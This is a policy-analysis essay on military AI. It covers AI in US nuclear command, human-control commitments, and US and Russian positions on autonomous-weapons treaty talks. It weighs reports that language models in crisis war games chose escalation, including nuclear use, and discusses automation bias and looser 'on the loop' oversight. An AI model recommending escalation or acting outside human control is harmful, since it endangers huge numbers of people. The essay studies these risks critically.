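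An AI warning system can report an attack that isn't happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, and a government that fears a surprise attack may accept more false positives.

Critics have less evidence about language models than they suggest. In July 2026 Kimball said that today's models "remain too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He attributed this view to many experts but cited only Shanahan's article from the previous September. Models had improved a great deal in those ten months, and Kimball cited no newer test. Models still make confident mistakes, and it is still hard to find out why.

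The more alarming half of the premise is that models recommend escalation. Klare wrote that Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama had all shown a tendency to escalate in war games, including "the precipitous use of nuclear weapons". He named no study, so his readers can't tell which versions he meant, how often they escalated or what the researchers had asked them to do. The version matters because each name covers a family of models that its maker updates every few months, so a result from 2024 applies mostly to versions that have since been replaced.

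In a typical crisis game, researchers ask a model to lead an invented country through a dispute, choosing each turn from actions that range from negotiation to nuclear attack. A finding that several models often choose nuclear attack is useful, especially if a military plans to use similar models to draft options. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* dismisses a crisis-game study from King's College London as hypothetical. This is a weak objection, because all research on how nuclear powers would fight each other is hypothetical.

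There are better reasons to be cautious about these results. The model plays the leader in these games, but under the Pentagon's declared policy it would be at most an adviser. A real staff would argue about its suggestions, ask for alternatives and know that millions of people could die. The model may treat the crisis as fiction, and a small change to its instructions or the list of actions might change what it does. Human players also sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games, so a model's rate of nuclear use means little unless people have played the same game.

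A more useful experiment would give military officers the same crisis with and without advice from a model, and compare their choices. Researchers could also plant an error in the advice and see how many officers noticed. In Shereshevsky's experiment on conventional strikes, people were warier of software than of human sources. If that held for nuclear decisions, officers might resist a model's advice to escalate. But this wariness would not help if they didn't know the advice came from a model.

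The evidence therefore supports the first half of the premise well, but Klare's version of the second half rests at best on applying research from games to real staffs. Horowitz also expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI. For nuclear war, they would have to gain that experience through exercises. Shanahan considers exercises essential but not sufficient, because no simulation captures the whole nuclear system in a crisis.

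### How far AI has entered nuclear command

The United States is modernising its whole nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system at an estimated cost of $154 billion over ten years. Klare wrote that AI is entering "every aspect" of it. He expects AI to calculate the paths of enemy missiles, guide interceptors and then generate possible responses, up to full-scale retaliation.

A bad calculation for an interceptor might let a missile through but wouldn't start a war, while a bad list of responses might. Klare says that AI will generate such lists, while Kimball says, more cautiously, that some AI advocates want it to. Klare acknowledged that he was working from unclassified sources, and his article cites no document for this use.

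Official statements support a more modest claim. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has publicly favoured AI since before Hegseth took office. Shanahan reported that its commander told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the technology subordinate to humans. A year later, according to Kimball, a new commander, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data.

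Correll linked this to the department's effort to build an "AI-first" workforce. His statement is the clearest evidence connecting Hegseth's agenda to nuclear forces, stronger than anything in the January memo. But he didn't say which systems use AI or whether any of them help choose nuclear options.

Outside experts disagree mainly about emphasis. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but they also mentioned work on cybersecurity for NC3. By September *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*,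 from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, described integration as under way.

These accounts are compatible if AI is first entering support functions, such as maintenance, that are far removed from advising a president. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials hoped AI would help with intelligence, maintenance and logistics, and speed up decisions and the delivery of orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who joined the panel after Shanahan's speech, also sees gains from AI in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that avoiding catastrophe comes first.

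AI Frontiers argues that militaries are not adopting AI for nuclear decisions at all, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to share that power. In China, for instance, the chairman of the Central Military Commission holds the authority to launch. This is a strong answer to anyone who fears that a government will let a machine launch missiles, but it doesn't answer Shanahan, who assumes that leaders keep the decision.

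The January memo doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but this omission is poor evidence of either a plan to automate nuclear command or a decision to keep AI out of it. Project Grant is the most likely connection to nuclear weapons because it concerns deterrence. If software misread how a nuclear-armed rival reacted to the project's "dynamic pressure", the pressure could provoke the crisis it was meant to prevent. But the memo doesn't say that the project involves nuclear forces, and neither Klare's article nor Kimball's speech and editorial mention the project, so the arms control argument is stronger if it doesn't rely on Project Grant.

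### The American commitment to human control

The United States still says that a person will control any use of nuclear weapons. Clarke's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, a fact sheet for the Arms Control Association, collects the main statements, which differ in what they require a person to do.

| Date | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Joint paper with Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
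| October 2022 | Biden's Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for all such actions, including decisions to end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Defense authorization act | Positive human actions in executing the president's decisions |
| May 2026 | Trump administration's report on the Nonproliferation Treaty | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use |

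The last statement matters most because Trump's officials made it four months after the January memo, so Hegseth's push for speed did not end the commitment. NSPM-11, which followed in June, does not mention nuclear weapons, and there is no public sign that it changed the policy. The Pentagon is preparing a nuclear strategy review in place of a formal posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). That review should show whether the commitment will last.

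The 2026 wording differs slightly from Biden's, adding "in all cases" but dropping the reference to all critical actions. A suspicious reader could argue that one person somewhere in the process would now be enough, while the older text put a person at each important step. But two sentences in diplomatic reports are weak evidence, and the drafters may simply have shortened the phrase.

Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action when the military carries out a president's nuclear decision. That provision doesn't cover the information that reaches the president, which is where Shanahan expects the trouble. The executive's promise does cover "informing" the decision, but it isn't law, so a president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

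The US promise of human control over nuclear use still leaves room for looser practice. The officials in The War Zone's account wanted humans to be "in or at least on the loop". A person on the loop can stop an automated action but doesn't have to approve it first, which is less control than US policy promises for nuclear use. They were describing AI's role in nuclear command generally, and they insisted that a machine alone would never decide to use a nuclear weapon. Still, their remark shows why "in the loop" needs a definition for each task.

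NTI (2025), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, raised the concern that a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other technologies can make that human's information unreliable. The six-step false alarm would comply with every statement in the table, because people informed the president and the president decided. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, and Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, likewise treat the agreement with China as only a starting point.

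### Firebreaks, and who should build them

Kimball gave his speech in July at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and Nuclear War, near Rome. He wants governments to build automated "firebreaks" into command systems, which would block any step toward nuclear use that lacked human approval. He would keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems. He would also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, or choosing new ones after a nuclear war had begun. He also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to an international body of experts on their use of AI in nuclear command. In his September editorial, he also called for independent audits.

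A firebreak would guard against a machine acting on its own, which governments already say they won't allow. It would not prevent the false alarm described earlier, because people approved each step. The ban on AI targeting would help more, because it would keep software from narrowing the president's options. Kimball's proposal to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation would help most, because a president who doesn't have to answer a warning within minutes can wait for better information, whether the error came from AI, a faulty radar or a tired officer.

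The same month, the Arms Control Association published *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), which takes a different approach and starts with the companies that build the most advanced models. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue that these companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules, and that the companies' decisions about releasing models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. According to the Arms Control Association, the organisers of this initiative want governments, AI firms and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit their options.

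Kimball is less hopeful about the companies. He told the assembly that the men who run them have a moral responsibility to help but "cannot be counted on", and he wants binding laws and agreements. The disagreement is partly about timing, because Shaw and his colleagues want to influence a model before anyone deploys it, while Kimball wants to limit what governments do with it afterwards.

Kimball's approach fits the problem of escalation better. A laboratory can make its model more accurate or better at indicating uncertainty, but it doesn't decide whether the model's summaries reach a nuclear warning centre. It could try to forbid that in a contract, but Hegseth wants every AI contract to allow any lawful use, and no law bars the military from using AI in nuclear planning. It is also unclear whether the laboratories want such a limit. During the contract dispute, Michael asked Amodei whether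 Anthropic would oppose the use of Claude in nuclear operations, such as shooting down incoming missiles, and Klare writes that Amodei reportedly said it would not.

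## The claim that US policy drives an arms race and weakens treaty talks

Most of the nuclear limits Kimball proposes would work only if Russia and China accepted them too. Campaign groups and some arms control writers fear that the Pentagon's acceleration makes such agreements less likely. They tend to combine two accusations: that American acceleration makes rivals accelerate, and that it blocks international rules that could slow everyone down.

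Either part of this claim could be true without the other. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow raced to build nuclear weapons while negotiating limits on them. A government can also obstruct a treaty without affecting what its rivals build.

### Who blames Washington for a race

Human Rights Watch comes closest to holding the United States responsible for what other countries do. In its March article, it urged governments to keep the United States from "leading the world down a dangerous slide" that nobody could reverse. "Leading" could mean that other countries will copy the United States, or only that the United States will go first. The group doesn't say which it means, or how the copying would happen.

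The other versions of the claim are weaker than they sound. PAX called the American AI strategy aggressive and warned that an AI arms race "can spiral out of control" if governments don't set limits, but it didn't claim that the strategy had started the race or sped it up. Stop Killer Robots blamed Russia as well as the US. Well before the January memo, it told the UN that both countries' weapons programmes showed that countries were already competing for military advantage, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

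Peter Quaranto, in the University of Notre Dame's *Peace Policy*, connects the arms race to Hegseth's January strategy. But he attributes the belief that there is a race, and that someone must win it, to "many national security elites". That belief can do harm even if it's wrong, because officials act on it.

In his CIGI article, Hiebert fears an "escalatory spiral" of accidents and miscalculations, and thinks China is well ahead in some areas. He also reports the only explicit causal prediction in this group, from Luke Barnes, the New York University researcher who warned of a race to the bottom among suppliers. Barnes expected the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic to affect rival countries as well, but when he made the prediction in March, he had no example of such a reaction.

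### What a reaction would look like

Supporting the claim requires tracing a rival's decision to a US decision. A Chinese budget document that cited Hegseth's memo as the reason for a new drone programme would be very good evidence. A sudden change in what the Chinese army buys soon after a US announcement about the same kind of weapon would be weaker evidence, but still useful.

None of these critics offers either. They mostly point to simultaneous growth on several sides and to Hegseth's own description of military AI as a "race". We would expect parallel growth if the big militaries were reacting to each other, but also if they were all reacting to cheaper commercial AI or to the effects of drones in Ukraine. Hegseth's use of the word reflects his beliefs about China but is weak evidence of how China responds to him.

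Hiebert's own evidence suggests that US policy isn't what drives China's military AI work. He cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of the Chinese army's procurement requests since 2022 and found that it was prototyping AI to pilot unmanned combat vehicles, track ships and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. That work began years before the January memo. The researchers also suggest a domestic motive, since China's leaders distrust their own officers and have purged more than half of the most senior ones since 2022. That distrust would give them a reason to want AI whatever the Pentagon does.

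In the clearest case of one country reacting to another, the United States was responding to China, the reverse of what the critics claim. Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, wrote of an "intensifying global arms race" when it covered the joint UN and Red Cross appeal in August. It also quoted New York Times reporting that Pentagon officials had concluded their combat drones lagged behind China's and had pushed American companies to do better. Anduril started making self-flying drones at a factory in Ohio three months ahead of schedule.

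The same article reports that the Pentagon requested nearly $55 billion for autonomous weapons for fiscal year 2027, an increase of 24,000 percent. That implies a previous figure of about $230 million, which is far too small to cover all Pentagon spending on autonomy and probably describes a single budget line. Still, a foreign defence ministry is more likely to react to a $55 billion request than to a six-page memo about procurement rules. Military budgets take a year or more to prepare, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of a visible response.

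### The reply that rivals were already racing

American defence officials have said for years that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to, according to the Congressional Research Service. On this view, Hegseth is catching up in a competition that others joined long ago. The Chinese procurement record supports at least the claim that China was already competing.

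The officials' reply doesn't settle whether US policy is now speeding up other countries' weapons programs. The officials also concede more than they may intend. If the United States might build these weapons because China does, Chinese planners can presumably reason the same way about the United States, and a heavily publicized American push gives them a reason to ask for more money. The critics could have made this argument from the Pentagon's own statements, which would have been better than quoting Hegseth's word "race" back at him.

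The actions of several sides show that military AI is growing. The claim that US policy is driving this growth is a plausible inference, based mostly on wording and on the general idea that militaries copy each other. Nobody has yet documented a case in which it did.

### Voluntary rules, and votes against them

The second accusation has a much better record to draw on, because diplomats have to vote, sign or refuse in front of other governments.

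For some time the United States was a leading promoter of voluntary rules for military AI. In November 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on its responsible use. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. The United States was also among more than 60 countries that signed a "Blueprint for Action" at a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI.

At the next summit, held in Spain in February 2026, the United States refused to sign the joint declaration, Pathways to Action. The declaration was not a treaty and was meant to put ideas from the two earlier summits into practice. Hiebert reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it. China, Russia and Israel also refused. The American refusal came a month after the January memo and reversed the position taken in Seoul. But it can't explain China's refusal, because China had already abstained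 in 2024 after endorsing the first summit's declaration in 2023.

The United States also changed its vote at the UN General Assembly, supporting a resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024 and opposing a similar one on 1 December 2025. The second resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The other opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. In practice, the resolution did little more than arrange three days of discussion in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation objected that it "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance of the subject. The discussion took place anyway, because the General Assembly decides by majority vote.

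The UN General Assembly passed a separate resolution on autonomous weapons that day by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Its catalogue entry, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), doesn't name the six opponents. A year earlier the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and Human Rights Watch (2024) did not list the United States among the opponents or abstainers. The vote on military AI is therefore clearer evidence that the US position changed.

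The January memo could not have caused any of these 2025 votes, because Hegseth signed it more than five weeks later. The memo and the votes may both stem from the administration's dislike of outside limits on AI.

Or the dislike may be broader than AI. In October 2026, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, while 178 countries voted for it, according to *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Governments had adopted that resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. Because the resolution concerns small arms, the US delegation probably didn't oppose it to protect Swarm Forge.

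A "no" vote also doesn't reliably show what a government will do at home. On the same day in December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States and Britain voted against the demand, though both had promised that kind of control in 2022. The Trump administration repeated the American promise five months after the vote.

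### What American diplomats cut in September

The most specific evidence comes from Geneva, where governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member countries. On 5 September 2026, those countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, a first step toward possible treaty talks, according to an AFP story in Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

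Three weeks later the Washington Post reported how that had happened, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had reviewed. American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards on the final day, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, cites the Post as reporting that they also deleted requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. The two countries had each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session and edited so quickly that smaller delegations couldn't keep up. Xinhua has an obvious interest in embarrassing Washington. The Ukrainian outlet NV has no such interest, and its *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement on AI* (2026) gives the same outline.

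The Post pointed out that several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in Directive 3000.09. The match isn't exact, because the directive allows some weapons to attack without a person reviewing each target. But it does require weapons to function as anticipated under realistic conditions, which is close to "predictable" and "reliable". So American diplomats apparently removed standards from an international text even though the Pentagon still had to meet them at home.

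This may be connected to the rewrite of the directive, which Trump had ordered in June. If the Pentagon expected to loosen its own rules, US diplomats had a reason not to promise the old ones to 127 other countries. Alternatively, they may have supported the rules as national policy but been unwilling to let anyone else interpret them. The East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, preferred something like the second explanation, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. It attributed the episode to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI, combined with Russia's distrust of Western-led rules. Until the new directive appears, the evidence doesn't strongly favour either explanation.

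### A week in Geneva

The CCW countries met again from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

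Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia held up the conference on its first day in a dispute over observers' rights. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed spending five years discussing nonbinding guidelines, which one frustrated delegate called "kicking the can down the road".

The CCW works by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries could stop an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed available.

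| Stage | What governments would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with weaker alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and nonbinding elements |
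| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate by consensus an instrument |

The final version gives them until 2028 and leaves open whether the result will bind anyone.

### Did the United States block the talks?

Løvold's headline blames both the United States and Russia, and he concludes that both got what they wanted, but his chronology puts more of the blame on Russia. Both countries gradually weakened the text until Thursday, and on Friday night the majority gave up a clearly binding protocol in the hope of winning them over. By 2 a.m., he names only Russia as still refusing. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of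 any kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia.

The United States therefore shares responsibility for the loss of the binding commitment, while Russia seems to have caused the last and most embarrassing retreats. If the Americans had supported a treaty all week, Russia could still have vetoed it, though perhaps less easily. But Russia has seldom minded being isolated on this subject. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat telling a 2023 UN debate that other delegations' priority was human control and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

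The United States asked for five years and a nonbinding text but accepted two years with the legal status undecided. It could have vetoed that result, so the talks were not blocked either. The new task is also a little more ambitious than the previous one. In November 2023 the CCW countries agreed only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and now they are supposed to produce the instrument itself. Human Rights Watch (2024) complained in January 2024 that a handful of major military powers kept blocking treaty negotiations, so this part of the problem predates Hegseth's appointment.

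People at the talks disagreed about the value of the result. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, thought it showed that multilateral diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but said the glass might be half empty, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). One campaigner told NPR it was a "nothing burger". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises the Guardian's bleak account, in which an overwhelming majority had wanted a binding treaty. The pessimists have a fair point about the consensus rule, which will give Russia and the United States the same veto in 2028 that they had this year.

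The claim that the United States resists binding rules is well supported by its conduct in three forums within a year. The claim that it weakened a particular text is also supported, if the Washington Post's sources are right. The claim that it did these things because of the drive for faster adoption is an inference. The Associated Press wrote that Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop such weapons, which is quite likely true, but it cited no American official who said so.

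American officials have given a different reason for opposing a ban. In a 2018 white paper, the government argued that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. If that's right, a broad ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The argument is weaker against a requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, since an unpredictable weapon would not have the accuracy the government describes.

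American opposition hasn't reduced support for a treaty, as measured by UN votes. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 156 countries backed the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In 2026 the number was 163, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Voting for such a resolution commits a country to little, though. The 2025 text called only for work "with a view to future negotiation", which disappointed Stop Killer Robots.

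### The treaty the campaigners want

Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries, wants a two-tier treaty. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that don't allow meaningful human control. A drone that identifies soldiers by their appearance, for example, would be illegal wherever an army used it. The second tier would regulate all other autonomous weapons to keep them under such control in practice.

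Human Rights Watch wants much the same, for several reasons. It expects autonomous weapons to struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they can't read subtle signs of what a person intends. It also fears that biases in their software would disproportionately harm women, people of colour and people with disabilities, and that nobody could fairly hold an operator responsible for an opaque system. PAX and the campaign group Privacy International ask governments to start treaty negotiations without delay. They also call on companies to stop developing or selling autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, and on investors to require this of the firms they finance, steps that don't depend on the agreement of 128 governments.

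Some supporters want to leave the CCW after November. Reuters reported that observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider a new process outside it. A group of willing countries could write its own treaty, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, and no single government could veto the text. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine ban, and they would probably stay out of this one too. Such a treaty wouldn't stop the Pentagon from building drone swarms, but it might affect where the Pentagon could put them, because an American ally that joined could refuse to host them.
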